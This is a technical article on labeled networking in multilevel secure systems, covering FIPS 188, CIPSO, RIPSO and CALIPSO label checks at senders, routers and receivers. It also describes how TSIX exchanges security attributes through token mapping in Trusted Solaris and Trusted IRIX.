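The US government made the format a standard for a time. NIST published it on 6 September 1994 as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 188, *Standard Security Label for Information Transfer*, and it took effect on 1 March 1995. It applied to federal systems whose agencies required labels on sensitive but unclassified data, although other authorities could adopt it for classified data.

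For network packets, FIPS 188 has the same layout as CIPSO: type 134, a length byte, a four-byte number and then tags. NIST kept the gaps in the tag numbering to stay compatible with the CIPSO draft. Tag types 1, 2 and 5 have the same formats in both specifications, so the company's label would have the same bytes under either one.

The four-byte number has a different name, the Tag Set Name, and a somewhat different purpose. It refers to an entry in a register of label definitions that NIST had set up. The entry gives the number, order, length and meaning of the tags, so a receiver can reject a label with the wrong structure. Under the CIPSO specification, organisations applied to IANA for a DOI, and neither specification explains how the two registries would avoid giving the same number to different organisations.

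One of the two tag types that NIST added, type 6, is a bitmap of the groups that may receive the data, such as an organisation's Personnel Office. A reader needs permission for every category on a label but needs to belong to only one of its release groups. The bits in tag type 6 are also reversed, so 0 means that a group may have the data and 1 means that it may not. If the Personnel Office is group 2 and nobody else may read a record, the byte is 11011111. A label can have both category and release group tags, in which case the receiver checks the level and categories first and the release groups last.

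This change also affects lists and ranges, since either can hold categories or release groups under FIPS 188. A list with the numbers 3 and 17 could mean that a reader needs permission for both, or that members of either group may read the data. The receiver has to check the register to find out which meaning applies.

Tag type 7 is free-form and can contain any data the network layer might need, such as a time stamp or the name of a policy in readable text. The organisation has to register the tag's full format. CIPSO's private tags serve a similar purpose, but their formats can stay secret within a domain. FIPS 188 defines five tag types and reserves the rest, so it has no private tag numbers.

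NIST allowed a label to be up to 255 bytes long, so a free-form tag can hold up to 247 bytes of data. But an IPv4 packet has only 40 bytes for all options, which leaves 32 for the free-form data. The label with 20 scattered categories would take 50 bytes as a list, so it is valid under FIPS 188 but does not fit in an IPv4 header. NIST also defined a second encoding for application programs, which put the label in their own messages. That encoding does not have the 40-byte limit, but routers do not read it.

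NIST withdrew FIPS 188 on 19 October 2015, along with five other standards, in *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015). Federal agencies no longer have to comply with FIPS 188. NIST had explained that January, in *Proposed Withdrawal of Six Federal Information Processing Standards* (2015), that other agencies now maintained this kind of data standard and that an executive order had made the National Archives responsible for controlled unclassified information. NIST received no comments on FIPS 188. The CIPSO format is now defined only by an expired draft and a withdrawn standard.

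## What senders, routers and receivers do with a label

In the small company's domain (DOI 5), the payroll record's label SECRET FINANCE is level 5 with category 3, written (5, {3}). Before the record can reach another multilevel host under that label, the sending kernel, any label-aware routers on the way and the receiving kernel must all check the label. StJohns and colleagues describe these checks most fully in their specification of CALIPSO, the packet label for IPv6. RIPSO and CIPSO have shorter versions of the procedure, which differ in which labels a machine must refuse and whether it tells the sender.

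### Sending

The sending kernel first chooses a DOI, because the numbers in the label depend on it. Under CALIPSO, it uses the first of these that exists:

1. a DOI requested by the protocol above IP
2. a DOI that the administrator has set for the destination host or network
3. the DOI of the sending interface
4. the system's default DOI.

Under CIPSO's simpler rule, the administrator assigns DOIs by interface, destination network or destination host, and a product needs to support only one of these methods.

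The kernel then translates its internal label into the numbers of that DOI. If the table has no equivalent, the kernel does not send the packet. Otherwise it compares the label with the range the administrator set for the outgoing interface, and sends the packet if the label is in range. If not, the kernel should return an error to the protocol that tried to send the data.

Each DOI on an interface has its own range because labels from different DOIs are not comparable. Many links need several DOIs. StJohns and colleagues give the example of a British military network in a NATO deployment, which might use a British DOI for traffic between British systems and a NATO DOI for other traffic.

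### Four packets at one interface

Suppose the company sets an interface's range from (2, no categories) to (5, {3, 17}). As with any label range, a packet's label must dominate the minimum, and the maximum must dominate it. All three labels must also have the same DOI. Here is what happens to four packets from DOI 5:

| Label | Level between 2 and 5? | Categories all in {3, 17}? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
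| (5, {3, 17}) | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| (3, {3}) | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| (5, {3, 20}) | Yes | No, the maximum lacks 20 | Fails |
| (1, none) | No, 1 is too low | Yes | Fails |

The minimum label has no categories, so a packet doesn't need any to meet it. If the minimum were (2, {3}), a packet labeled (3, none) would fail because it lacks category 3, even though its level is in range.

A program that compares CIPSO category bitmaps as numbers will wrongly accept the packet labeled (5, {3, 20}). The packet's bitmap is 10 00 08 in hexadecimal, which is smaller than the maximum's, 10 00 40. The program should instead compare the bitmaps bit by bit and reject the packet if any bit is 1 in the packet's bitmap and 0 in the maximum's.

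The wording of the IETF's CIPSO draft could lead to a similar mistake. Under the draft, a host rejects labels "greater than" its maximum or "less than" its minimum, but (5, {3, 20}) is neither. It is incomparable with the maximum because it has category 20 but lacks 17. The draft's rule for outgoing packets avoids the problem by requiring the label to lie between the two limits. StJohns and colleagues treat incomparable labels as a separate case, which they call disjoint, and require the machine to reject them too.

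### Crossing a router

A label-aware router checks each packet twice. On entry, it checks that it recognises the DOI, that the receiving interface permits that DOI, and that the label is within the interface's range. After choosing an exit interface, it checks the DOI and label against that interface's settings. The entry check catches data that should not have been on the network it came from, and the exit check keeps data off a network that is not approved for it.

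The router normally compares the label as it arrived. Housley points out that intermediate systems do not usually translate labels into a local format. The router therefore needs only the numbers each interface accepts, not the names they stand for, such as FINANCE for category 3. It handles a packet addressed to itself as a receiving host would.

The configuration guide for release 12.2 of Cisco's IOS router software gives an example of RIPSO. A router has three Ethernet interfaces, all for general service (GENSER) traffic. Ethernet 0 is for Confidential packets, Ethernet 1 is for Secret packets, and Ethernet 2 takes both levels. A Confidential packet that arrives on Ethernet 2 can leave through Ethernet 0 but not through Ethernet 1. A single-level interface accepts only packets at its own level, even though a Secret process would be allowed to read Confidential data.

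The label-aware routers that StJohns and colleagues knew of did not use labels to choose a path. Such a router can pick the shortest route and then drop the packet because its label is out of range for the exit interface, even though a longer route would have accepted it. Kent wrote that routing protocols would have to include label information before routers could avoid this.

No dedicated router is known to support CIPSO, so multilevel hosts route the traffic on CIPSO networks. According to Oracle, a Solaris Trusted Extensions gateway skips routes that do not meet the security requirements. The rules can depend on the type of label. The older Trusted Solaris 8 required a CIPSO label to be within the route's range, but a RIPSO label and its authority flags had to match the route's settings exactly.

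### Receiving

The receiving kernel repeats the router's entry checks, then translates the label into its internal form and passes it up with the data. Under CALIPSO, both routers and hosts must first verify a checksum in the option and drop the packet if it is wrong.

After a packet passes these checks, the kernel must still check whether the receiving program may have the data. In Oracle's Trusted Extensions, the packet's label and DOI must be consistent with those of the receiving process or its zone (a separate compartment of the system, normally with one label). However, on a multilevel port, a process with a special privilege can receive packets at labels other than its own. The process must either run in the global zone, which administers the system, or have a label that dominates the packet's.

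RIPSO and CIPSO treat incoming packets with low labels differently. Kent's input procedure has three steps:

1. Check that the level byte is one of the assigned codes.
2. Check that the level is no higher than the interface's maximum.
3. Check that the combination of authority flags is on the interface's list for incoming packets.

These steps don't include a minimum-level check, though Kent requires one for outgoing packets. An Unclassified packet with permitted flags can therefore enter through an interface whose range is Confidential to Secret. This is consistent with the reading rule, which lets a Secret process read Unclassified data. But the host cannot send an Unclassified reply, because it would be below the interface's minimum. One-way messages therefore work at that level, but TCP connections do not, because TCP requires acknowledgments.

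A CIPSO host must reject any packet labeled below its minimum, and CALIPSO tests both the low and high limits on every interface in both directions. The low limit catches packets that do not belong on the network, which may be a sign of a wrong setting or a forged label, but it does not directly protect secrets. *Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers* (Baker, 1995) likewise recommended that routers on networks with several security levels have a lower and an upper limit for RIPSO labels on each interface.

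### What the administrator has to set

These checks depend on settings that someone has to enter correctly on every machine. Kent defines twelve such settings for RIPSO. In both specifications, "port" means a network interface, not the port number that identifies a program.

| Setting | RIPSO | CIPSO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits for the whole machine | SYSTEM-LEVEL-MAX, SYSTEM-LEVEL-MIN | HOST_LABEL_MAX, HOST_LABEL_MIN |
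| Limits for each interface | PORT-LEVEL-MAX, PORT-LEVEL-MIN | PORT_LABEL_MAX, PORT_LABEL_MIN |
| Flag combinations for the whole machine | SYSTEM-AUTHORITY-IN, SYSTEM-AUTHORITY-OUT | None |
| Flag combinations for each interface | PORT-AUTHORITY-IN, PORT-AUTHORITY-OUT | None |
| Whether packets must have a label | PORT-BSO-REQUIRED-RECEIVE, PORT-BSO-REQUIRED-TRANSMIT | Optional setting for incoming packets, without a set name |
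| Label for unlabeled packets | PORT-IMPLICIT-LABEL | Default label for the interface, without a set name |
| Flags on error messages | PORT-AUTHORITY-ERROR | None |
| DOI for outgoing packets | None | PORT_DOI, NET_DOI or HOST_DOI |

CIPSO's limits are whole labels, so they cover categories as well as levels. RIPSO's limits cover only levels, and the administrator has to list the permitted flag combinations separately. Kent advised vendors not to make people enter the combinations as bit patterns. He suggested a shorthand such as COMB(GENSER,NSA,SCI)+COMB(SIOP-ESI,NSA,SCI), which permits any combination of the flags within either set of parentheses. This expression permits 12 combinations, including the one with no flags.

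An interface's limits must fall within those of the whole machine. A RIPSO host with three interfaces needs 28 settings, four for the machine and eight for each interface. A CIPSO host that handles only one label needs only one setting, NET_LABEL, and must reject any incoming label that is not equivalent to it.

### Packets without labels

RIPSO and CIPSO both accommodate hosts that cannot write labels by letting an administrator give an interface a default label, which the machine applies to every unlabeled packet that arrives there. This works if all unlabeled hosts on that network operate at the same label. Trusted Extensions allows a default label for each host, so two unlabeled hosts on the same network can have different labels. According to Oracle, a gateway passes a packet between two unlabeled hosts only if their default labels match.

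When a gateway adds a label to a packet for a labeled network, StJohns and colleagues require it to use the highest label assigned to the sending host, if it knows that label. Otherwise it must use the maximum label of the interface on which the packet arrived. They call this the only safe value, because the gateway has no other information about the data. A packet containing only the lunch menu would then get the maximum label of the company's interface, (5, {3, 17}), and programs without clearance for both FINANCE and R&D could not read it.

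A gateway may remove labels from packets going the other way only if local policy explicitly permits it. Cisco's guide shows both operations on Ethernet 0 in the earlier example, in a version where the hosts there do not understand RIPSO:

- A packet from one of these hosts arrives without a label, and the router treats it as Confidential GENSER.
- If the packet leaves through Ethernet 2, the router adds that label.
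- When a labeled Confidential packet comes back, the router removes the label before sending it out through Ethernet 0.

An unconfigured Cisco interface treats unlabeled packets as Unclassified GENSER and does not label outgoing packets. Unlabeled packets therefore pass through as they would on an ordinary router.

Removing a label by mistake is more serious. Gont and colleagues warn that if a router strips the label, the receiver will probably drop the packet, but it may accept it and apply the wrong label. If the receiver's default label is too low, this exposes the data.

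A sender may not know whether the destination requires labels. For interfaces where labels are optional, Kent recommended sending packets unlabeled at first, because few unclassified networks used the option. If the destination needs a label, it returns a Parameter Problem error, and the sender must remember to label later packets to that destination. A TCP connection can survive the initial failure because the IETF's *TCP Specification* (2022) forbids TCP to abort a connection over this kind of error. The method fails if the destination drops unlabeled packets without returning an error.

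### One label for each TCP connection

TCP, the protocol behind most web and file transfers, delivers data as one continuous stream of bytes, without marking where one packet ended and the next began. If a connection's label changed from (3, {3}) to (5, {3, 17}) halfway through, the receiving program could not reliably determine which bytes needed which protection. StJohns and colleagues therefore require a connection to keep the same DOI and label throughout. A trusted program that works at several labels can open a separate connection for each.

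The label is also part of the connection's identity. TCP normally distinguishes connections by four values, the source and destination addresses and port numbers. On a multilevel host, two programs with different labels may have connections with the same four values, so the kernel needs the label as a fifth to deliver each packet to the right connection. StJohns and colleagues describe each label as a separate virtual network on the same physical network.

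Without the fifth value, the two programs would also compete for port numbers, which could leak information. A TOP SECRET program could occupy a port for a second to signal a 1 and leave it free to signal a 0. An UNCLASSIFIED program could read the message by repeatedly trying to use the same port. This is a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant for communication. StJohns and colleagues mention that using the label to identify connections reduces the capacity of a known covert channel, but they do not describe the channel.

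Under RFC 793, the original TCP specification of 1981, a receiver was supposed to send a reset and abort an existing connection if a packet arrived for it with a different label. Gont (2012), in *Processing of IP Security/Compartment and Precedence Information by TCP*, pointed out that an attacker could use this rule to abort other people's connections. The attacker would need to forge a packet with the wrong label and an acceptable sequence number (TCP's count of the bytes sent), but not a valid acknowledgment number, because TCP checked the label before the acknowledgment number.

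Gont proposed that TCP discard such packets and log them as security violations. His draft expired later in 2012 without becoming a standard. The risk may have been small on multilevel systems, since StJohns and colleagues knew of none in use whose TCP identified connections as RFC 793 specifies. When the label is part of a connection's identity, a packet with a different label does not belong to that connection.

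Software that identifies traffic by addresses and ports can confuse flows that differ only in their labels. StJohns and colleagues list the Session Initiation Protocol, which sets up Internet calls, among the protocols that might have this problem. Ordinary web traffic, though, had run on multilevel networks for about two decades without special changes.

### UDP services that mix labels

UDP sends separate messages instead of a continuous stream, so each message can have its own label. Suppose one client sends a trusted file server a request labeled (3, {3}) and another labeled (5, {3, 17}). The server's operating system must make sure that the label on each reply packet fits the data in it.

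A program that listens for UDP messages can have its own label range. If the range's minimum and maximum are both (5, {3}), the kernel delivers only messages with exactly that label. A file server with a range from (2, none) to (5, {3, 17}) would receive both of the client's requests. The server must then keep the requests separate itself, so only trusted programs should have such a range.

Housley contrasts labeling every packet with setting a label once, when two hosts open a connection, and applying it to everything they send over that connection. The second method suits the hosts because the label does not have to fit into each packet's header, but it suits routers less well because most of them do not keep track of connections.

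### Error messages and silence

Hosts and routers normally report delivery problems to the sender in messages of the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP). RIPSO and CIPSO use ICMP for label errors too, whereas CALIPSO mostly requires silence:

| Problem | RIPSO and CIPSO | CALIPSO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required label is missing | Parameter Problem, "option missing" | A router drops the packet at the exit; a reply is optional |
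| Label is invalid or unrecognised | Parameter Problem, with a pointer to the fault | Drop without a reply |
| Label is out of range on arrival | Destination Unreachable, "administratively prohibited" | Drop without a reply |
| Label is out of range at a router's exit | RIPSO leaves this to the system; CIPSO requires a drop | Drop; a reply is optional |

CIPSO also uses the "administratively prohibited" message when a label is too large for the packet header. A user who gets this message may be allowed to send the data, but its label may have too many categories to fit.

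An error message needs its own label. Kent gives it the lowest level allowed on the interface, with flags that the administrator has chosen. The reply can then leave the machine, but its label may be too low for its contents, because ICMP errors include the header and at least the first eight bytes of data from the rejected packet. If a Top Secret packet arrives at an interface whose range is Confidential to Secret, the reply can contain a few bytes of that packet under a Confidential label.

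The reply also shows that a machine exists and that it refuses a certain label. An attacker who could forge labels could try them one at a time and learn which ones the machine accepts. RIPSO has four levels and 32 combinations of its five flags, so 128 packets would test every possible label.

Low-labeled replies could create a covert channel as well. A Trojan horse running at Top Secret could send packets that a router will reject, and a Confidential program on the same host might be able to see the errors that come back. Each reply, or its absence, would pass one bit down to the Confidential program. Kent called his error procedures the least restrictive that RIPSO permits and allowed administrators and protection authorities to forbid replies to out-of-range packets.

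CIPSO avoids lowering the label. The IETF draft lets the machine either put the rejected packet's own label on the reply or send no reply. The draft acknowledges that the result is usually the same. If the company's interface rejects a packet labeled (5, {3, 20}), a reply with that label is also out of range and cannot leave through that interface. Senders therefore often don't receive CIPSO's error messages for out-of-range labels.

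Baker recommended in 1995 that routers silently drop packets with out-of-range RIPSO labels and count them. StJohns and colleagues made it a rule to send no error message when a packet's label fails the checks on arrival. When a label fails the checks as the packet leaves a router, an administrator can turn error messages on, but they should be off by default, and any message must have the rejected packet's label. A router may also report ordinary problems, such as an unreachable host, for packets that have passed the entry checks, again using the packet's label.

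If a machine doesn't reply to packets whose labels it rejects, it can't copy part of a sensitive packet into a reply with a lower label. Someone who can send and receive at an accepted label can still learn that the machine accepts it, because a packet with that label may get an ordinary answer.

Dropping packets without an error message makes faults harder to find. Suppose a program sends a packet labeled (5, {3, 20}) and gets no answer. The server could be switched off, a cable could be cut, a router could have the wrong DOI, or category 20 could be missing from one interface's maximum. The program times out in every case. StJohns and colleagues add that even when a machine sends an error message, a router on the way back may drop it because of its label.

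The reason for the drop should still be in a log. Under CALIPSO, a machine should record each rejected packet as a security fault and note whether its label was below the range, above it or disjoint from it. Cisco's routers can send such reports to a central collection host. The engineer may not have permission to read them, so finding the cause can require a security officer who knows which machine's log to check.

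## Sending more than a label: TSIX

A file server often needs more than a request's sensitivity label to decide whether to grant it. For example, a user called darius might run a payroll program at SECRET FINANCE on one multilevel host, and the program might request a file from a server on another. The label is enough for the mandatory check, but the file also has ordinary permissions, so the server needs darius's user and group IDs. If the program has a privilege that exempts it from some checks, the server needs that information too. For its log, the server needs the audit ID, which identifies the person who logged in and stays the same if they switch to another account.

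These attributes do not fit in a packet header. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* gives the sizes of four of them in Trusted Solaris, the predecessor of Trusted Extensions. A sensitivity label takes 36 bytes, a clearance (the highest label at which the process may work) another 36, a set of privileges 16, and additional audit information 24. Together they take 112 bytes, but an IPv4 header has room for only 40 bytes of options.

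The workstation maker SGI extended CIPSO to carry a little more information in the header. Its version, SGIPSO, added private tags for user IDs and for integrity labels, which rate how trustworthy data is. Only SGI's own multilevel system, Trusted IRIX, could make full use of these tags.

With TSIX (Trusted Security Information Exchange), the sending host puts the attributes in front of the program's data, in a part of the packet that routers do not read and where the 40-byte limit does not apply. To save space, it sends short numbers called tokens in place of the full values. The two hosts agree on what each token means.

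### MaxSix, DNSIX and the votes of July 1992

TSIX came from TSIG, the vendors' forum behind CIPSO. The group received its charter in April 1990. Ross and colleagues list 13 participants, including Cray, Data General, Digital Equipment Corporation, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Oracle, Sun and the security software company SecureWare. Many of these vendors also belonged to Project MAX, a consortium that paid for MaxSix, a shared implementation of trusted networking.

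Meanwhile, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had its own specification, DNSIX, for exchanging security information on its networks. In 1992 the agency was collecting proposals for version 3.0, including MaxSix and rival proposals from two vendors, Digital and Addamax. It had sent the MaxSix documents to 22 vendors, but only IBM and Digital had returned comments.

TSIG's Trusted Sessions Working Group met that July. It had written a general framework for sending attributes with a session (a continuing exchange between two programs), and vendors were adding "profiles" that described how particular systems would use it. According to Barlow's *Minutes of the Trusted Sessions Working Group (TSESS)*, the group approved the MaxSix profile with small edits, along with three other documents. Paul Vazquez of the DIA then said he thought DNSIX 3.0 had to include RIPSO labels, and that token mapping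 and a standard programming interface were desirable but optional. He said compatibility with DNSIX 2.1 no longer mattered because no DIA site had installed it.

The group concluded that writing a profile for every candidate would not produce a single standard. It withdrew its approval and voted on each document separately:

| Document | Yes | No | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework for a trusted session protocol | 6 | 0 | 3 |
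| Commercial Multi-level Distributed Security profile | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| MaxSix 2.0 profile | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Trusted Realm Environment Exchange Service | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Barlow explains the vote against MaxSix as a decision to wait for DNSIX 3.0, and the group reserved the right to reconsider the profile. TSIG's closing session accepted the other three documents by 14 votes to 1, with 7 abstentions. Some attendees objected that profiles still did not guarantee that all secure systems could work together. Two products could both follow the framework but use different profiles.

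MaxSix survived the vote, but its design changed. Its original protocol, msix, put the tokens in the network layer, alongside the packet's addresses. Ross and colleagues report that by 1995 the vendors were phasing out msix because they thought hosts should negotiate attributes at the session layer, above TCP and UDP. MaxSix's new "tsix" option combined an opening handshake from DNSIX with TSIG's protocol for the attributes. Sun and SGI both shipped TSIX in their multilevel systems, and their manuals describe how it worked.

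### The header in front of the data

TSIX has two protocols. The Security Attribute Modulation Protocol (SAMP) defines the header that holds the attributes. The Security Attribute Token Mapping Protocol (SATMP) lets hosts find out what the tokens in that header mean.

The sending system puts the SAMP header in front of the outgoing data as if the program had written it. TCP or UDP then delivers the header and data together. The receiving system removes the header before the program gets the data, so ordinary programs need no changes. Only the trusted part of each operating system handles the header, which prevents programs from forging attributes. The receiving host still has to trust the sending host and the network between them, and SGI required customers to secure the cables physically.

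The hosts may agree to send all, some or none of these attributes:

| Purpose | Attributes |
| --- | --- |
| Mandatory access control | Sensitivity label, clearance, integrity label, nationality caveats |
| Ordinary permissions | User ID, group IDs, access control list |
| Exemptions from checks | Privileges, which SGI calls capabilities |
| Auditing | Audit ID, process ID, session ID, additional audit information |
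| Other | Information label, process attributes |

Nationality caveats restrict data to citizens of certain countries. Information labels describe how sensitive data actually is, which may be less than its sensitivity label indicates. Operating systems displayed information labels for users' convenience and did not use them to decide access. Sun dropped them in Trusted Solaris 7.

With UDP, every packet has its own SAMP attributes. With TCP, the two systems exchange the full set when they open a connection, before either program can use the connection. For each connection, the receiving system then keeps a composite set of the latest attributes it has received, with defaults for any that are missing. It uses this set for its own checks and to answer programs that request the sender's attributes.

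The attributes can apparently change during a TCP connection, since TSIX's programming interface has one call for the attributes of the last byte a program read and another for those of the next byte. A SAMP header is part of the stream, so it can mark exactly where the attributes change. CALIPSO requires one label for the whole connection because labels in packet headers can't mark that point.

### Tokens and domains of translation

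Each token is four bytes long. The four Trusted Solaris attributes that take 112 bytes in full would need 16 bytes as tokens, plus the rest of the header. A process usually sends many messages under the same label and user ID, so the hosts can work out a token's meaning once and reuse it.

A token such as 42 has no meaning by itself, so the hosts need a shared form of each attribute that both can translate to and from their own. In Trusted IRIX, the shared form is text. In SGI's example, one system stores SECRET as 3 and another stores it as 30. The first translates its 3 into the word SECRET, and the second translates that word into 30.

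In TSIX, a domain of translation (DOT) is the set of tables for such a translation. For sensitivity labels, a DOT does much the same job as CIPSO's domain of interpretation. But each attribute has its own DOT, so two hosts can use one for labels and another for user names. The DOT for user names could match the account darius on one host to dcouch on the other.

Ross and colleagues considered these domains more flexible than CIPSO's. The values can be text or integers, administrators can add new attributes, and the hosts can choose a domain when they make contact. Adding an attribute to CIPSO requires a new tag, which everyone has to agree on and implement first.

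Some attributes are hard to translate. Vendors divided administrator powers differently, so a privilege on one system might have no equivalent on another. SGI says that mapping privileges is often difficult or impossible and that administrators should rely on defaults. Sites can avoid translating user IDs by giving each person the same ID on every machine, which most large installations already did.

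Sun could avoid tokens between its own machines by using TSOL, a protocol it derived from SAMP. TSOL has a similar header that holds the attributes in binary form. Oracle advises using TSIX between two Trusted Solaris machines if their labels have the same names but different binary values. If the binary values match and only the names differ, TSOL is sufficient. TSOL saves the work of mapping tokens, but it sends longer attributes and requires both machines to interpret the bits in the same way.

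### From first contact to a cached token

An administrator first has to describe the remote host, which on Trusted IRIX is done in a file called rhost.conf. The file specifies whether the host uses TSIX, packet labels only or no labels, which label range applies to it, which attributes it must supply, and what values to use for any it omits. An entry can cover one address or a whole network. To find the entry for 128.1.1.1, the system tries that address first, then 128.1.1.0 and so on, up to 0.0.0.0, which covers every host without a more specific entry.

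SGI's *satmp* manual page, copied by the *nix Documentation Project, divides the token protocol, SATMP, into three exchanges: an initial handshake, token mapping and token resolution. It does not give the individual messages. On Trusted Solaris, a background program called tokmapd does this work, converting between tokens and values. Oracle writes that it answers requests from its own kernel and from the token servers on other hosts. Together, the two descriptions suggest roughly the following sequence when darius's payroll program first connects to the file server. The token numbers are invented.

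1. The sending kernel looks up the file server in its database. The entry describes a TSIX host for which the label and user are mandatory attributes.
2. The token servers on the two hosts perform the handshake. For each required attribute, they find a DOT that both support.
3. The sending kernel requests tokens for its two values. Its token server converts them to the shared form, SECRET FINANCE and darius, and the mapping exchange associates these with tokens 42 and 7 for use between the two hosts.
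4. The kernel writes 42 and 7 into a SAMP header and sends it ahead of the program's data.
5. The receiving kernel removes the header. If it does not yet have the meaning of a token, it requests it from its own token server, which can get it from the sender's through the resolution exchange. SECRET FINANCE becomes the server's own numbers for that level and category, and darius becomes dcouch.
6. The receiving kernel checks these attributes against the program that is waiting for the data, and delivers the data if they pass.
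7. Both hosts store the results. The next message under SECRET FINANCE from darius has the same tokens, 42 and 7, and needs no further exchange.

The check in step 6 has changed over time on Trusted IRIX. In SGI's *Networking With Trusted IRIX/CMW* (1996), the receiving process's label must dominate the data's. In the *nix Documentation Project's *trusted_networking*, a copy of another SGI manual page, the labels must be equal. In both versions, the sender's user ID must also be on the access control list of the receiving program's socket (its end of the connection).

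Trusted Solaris keeps its tokens on disk, with a cache in memory that holds 10 entries for each type of attribute by default. If the tokens on disk are inconsistent when tokmapd starts, it deletes them all and begins again. An administrator can flush the tokens for one remote host with the program tokmapctl.

Deleting tokens on a running system is risky. Oracle advises administrators to reboot if they stop tokmapd and remove its files, probably because the kernel may still have old tokens cached. If token 42 used to mean SECRET FINANCE and the new files assign it to UNCLASSIFIED, a kernel with the old meaning would apply the wrong label. When Trusted IRIX's token server registers with the kernel, it supplies a generation number for the token database, according to the *nix Documentation Project's *satmp_init*. The kernel could use that number to recognise tokens from an earlier database.

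### When a token has no meaning

If the hosts have no DOT in common for a required attribute, or if a SAMP header lacks a mandatory attribute, the receiving host uses the default from its database. If there is no default, it refuses access, dropping the packet if it came by UDP and closing the connection if it came by TCP.

If the receiving host can't resolve a token, it has no usable value. According to Ross and colleagues, a MaxSix host must be able to resolve every attribute value it receives, and it rejects packets with values it can't interpret.

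Token mapping adds a way for communication to fail even when the network is working, because the other host's token server may not answer. By default, tokmapd waits five seconds for a reply and resends its request up to five times, so about half a minute can pass before it gives up. Data General, one of TSIG's members, sold a similar system called Trusted IP, which also used a background program to translate attributes. According to the company's manual page *dn6*, if that program was not running, the kernel refused every new session with the error "Protocol driver not attached".

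These failures can be hard to diagnose from the server's side. On Trusted IRIX, if the sender's attributes are outside the range of the receiving process, the system resets the connection before the server program receives it. The client sees the message "connection closed by remote host", and the server program has no record of the attempt.

Defaults can cover more than the label. SGI suggests treating everything from an unlabeled host as unclassified, of low integrity, and sent by a guest with no capabilities. On Trusted Solaris, the administrator can also use the allowed_privs setting to list the privileges that a TSIX host may send, and the receiving host removes any others. Without this limit, a badly run machine could send a privilege that exempts its programs from checks on every server it contacts. A separate setting, forced_privs, supplies privileges for a host that does not send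 any.

### A server that replies at its client's label

Most programs never deal with TSIX directly, because the kernel attaches the attributes of the sending process to each message. A server that works with clients at several labels needs to read those attributes itself. TSIG defined a library of calls for this, libt6, which both Sun and SGI supplied. In principle, a programmer could use the same calls on either system, regardless of how the attributes reached that system.

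Oracle illustrates the library with a small server that announces meetings. It has three messages, one each for CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and each client should get only the message for its own label. The server works like this:

1. It raises its clearance to the highest label on the system, so that it can later work at any client's label. This takes a privilege called proc_setclr.
2. It opens port 10000 as a multilevel port, which takes another privilege, net_mac_read.
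3. When a client connects, the server creates a child process (a copy of itself) to deal with it.
4. The child calls t6alloc_blk to reserve space for a sensitivity label, and then t6recvfrom, which returns the client's request and its label together.
5. The child extracts the label with t6get_attr and changes its own label to match, using a third privilege, proc_set_sl.
6. It looks for a message with that label and sends it with an ordinary send call. The kernel attaches the child's label, which is now the same as the client's.

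A client running at CONFIDENTIAL gets an announcement of a staff meeting at 1:00 pm in room 200. The same program running at SECRET gets one for a managers' meeting at 10:00 am in room 303. If there is no message for the client's label, the child process exits without replying and the connection closes.

Each child process has all three messages in its memory, including the TOP SECRET one. A mistake in the comparison in step 6 could therefore make the child send the TOP SECRET text to a CONFIDENTIAL client, and the kernel would label it CONFIDENTIAL. Administrators have to trust the server's code as well as the operating system, and should give these privileges only to programs that someone has checked.

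Trusted Solaris also has a simpler way to answer at the right label. A server with the privilege net_reply_equal automatically replies at the label of the last message it received. The meeting server has to turn this privilege off because it chooses the label of each reply itself.

A program can also set attributes on outgoing messages, either for one message with t6sendto or as the default for a connection with t6set_endpt_default. Attributes set for a single message override the connection's defaults, which override the attributes of the process. Each kind of change needs its own privilege on Trusted Solaris. For example, net_upgrade_sl lets a program raise a message's label, net_downgrade_sl lets it lower the label, and net_setid lets it change the user or group ID.

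Some restrictions apply whatever privileges a program has. The clearance on a message must dominate its label, and the label must be within the ranges for the sending host, the destination and the next host on the route. Programs can read the audit ID, process ID and session ID but cannot change them. If a program could change the audit ID, its actions could be attributed to someone else in another machine's log.

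The library works even if the sender does not use TSIX. A server can call t6recvfrom on a message from an ordinary Solaris machine and get a full set of attributes, all taken from the receiving host's own database. A program that relies on the user ID may therefore need to distinguish a value the sender supplied from an administrator's default. According to Oracle, Trusted Solaris has a call that lists the attributes that came from defaults.

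Portability was also limited, because the extended calls are on by default in Trusted Solaris but a program has to turn them on in Trusted IRIX. It does this with t6ext_attr, which requires the CAP_NETWORK_MGT capability, according to the *nix Documentation Project's *t6ext_attr*. Once a trusted program has turned the calls on, the IRIX kernel stops enforcing its delivery rules for that program, which must then apply the security policy itself.

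### Using TSIX with a packet label

Routers do not read SAMP headers, so a network whose routers check labels still needs RIPSO or CIPSO. MaxSix let administrators choose a session protocol and a packet label separately for each remote host, but Ross and colleagues show that only some combinations worked:

| Session protocol | Packet labels it works with |
| --- | --- |
| standard (no session attributes) | None, msix, msix 1.0, CIPSO, RIPSO, DNSIX |
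| dnsix | DNSIX |
| tsix | CIPSO, RIPSO, DNSIX |

The DNSIX packet label is very similar to RIPSO's but uses the DIA's own values. The dnsix session option performs a handshake but does not send attributes.

Ross and colleagues give the example of two MaxSix hosts on either side of a RIPSO router. The packet header contains only the sensitivity label, which is all the router needs. The hosts use tsix to exchange seven attributes: the sensitivity and information labels, privileges, user ID, login user ID, group ID and session ID. The router forwards these as ordinary data.

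In Trusted Solaris 7, an administrator could combine TSIX with RIPSO, with CIPSO's tag type 1, or with no packet label. The last option, which MaxSix's table does not include, would suit a network without label-aware routers.

A packet can therefore have two labels, one in its IP header and one in its SAMP header. The 1996 edition of *Networking With Trusted IRIX/CMW* specifies that the IP label is no longer used for policy in traffic between TSIX hosts, so the receiving host relies on the SAMP attributes. Routers can use only the IP label.

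A packet's RIPSO label does not always match the label of its data. Trusted Solaris puts the same fixed RIPSO label on every packet to a given host, and Oracle acknowledges that this does not fully meet Kent's specification. If the administrator sets the fixed label to TOP SECRET SCI, a CONFIDENTIAL message also carries that label, and a router may refuse to send it over a CONFIDENTIAL link. If the fixed label is CONFIDENTIAL, a router could send SECRET data over that link. To prevent this, the administrator has to set the host's label range so that the sending kernel refuses to send that host anything above CONFIDENTIAL.

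## Why labeled hosts from different vendors often failed to interoperate

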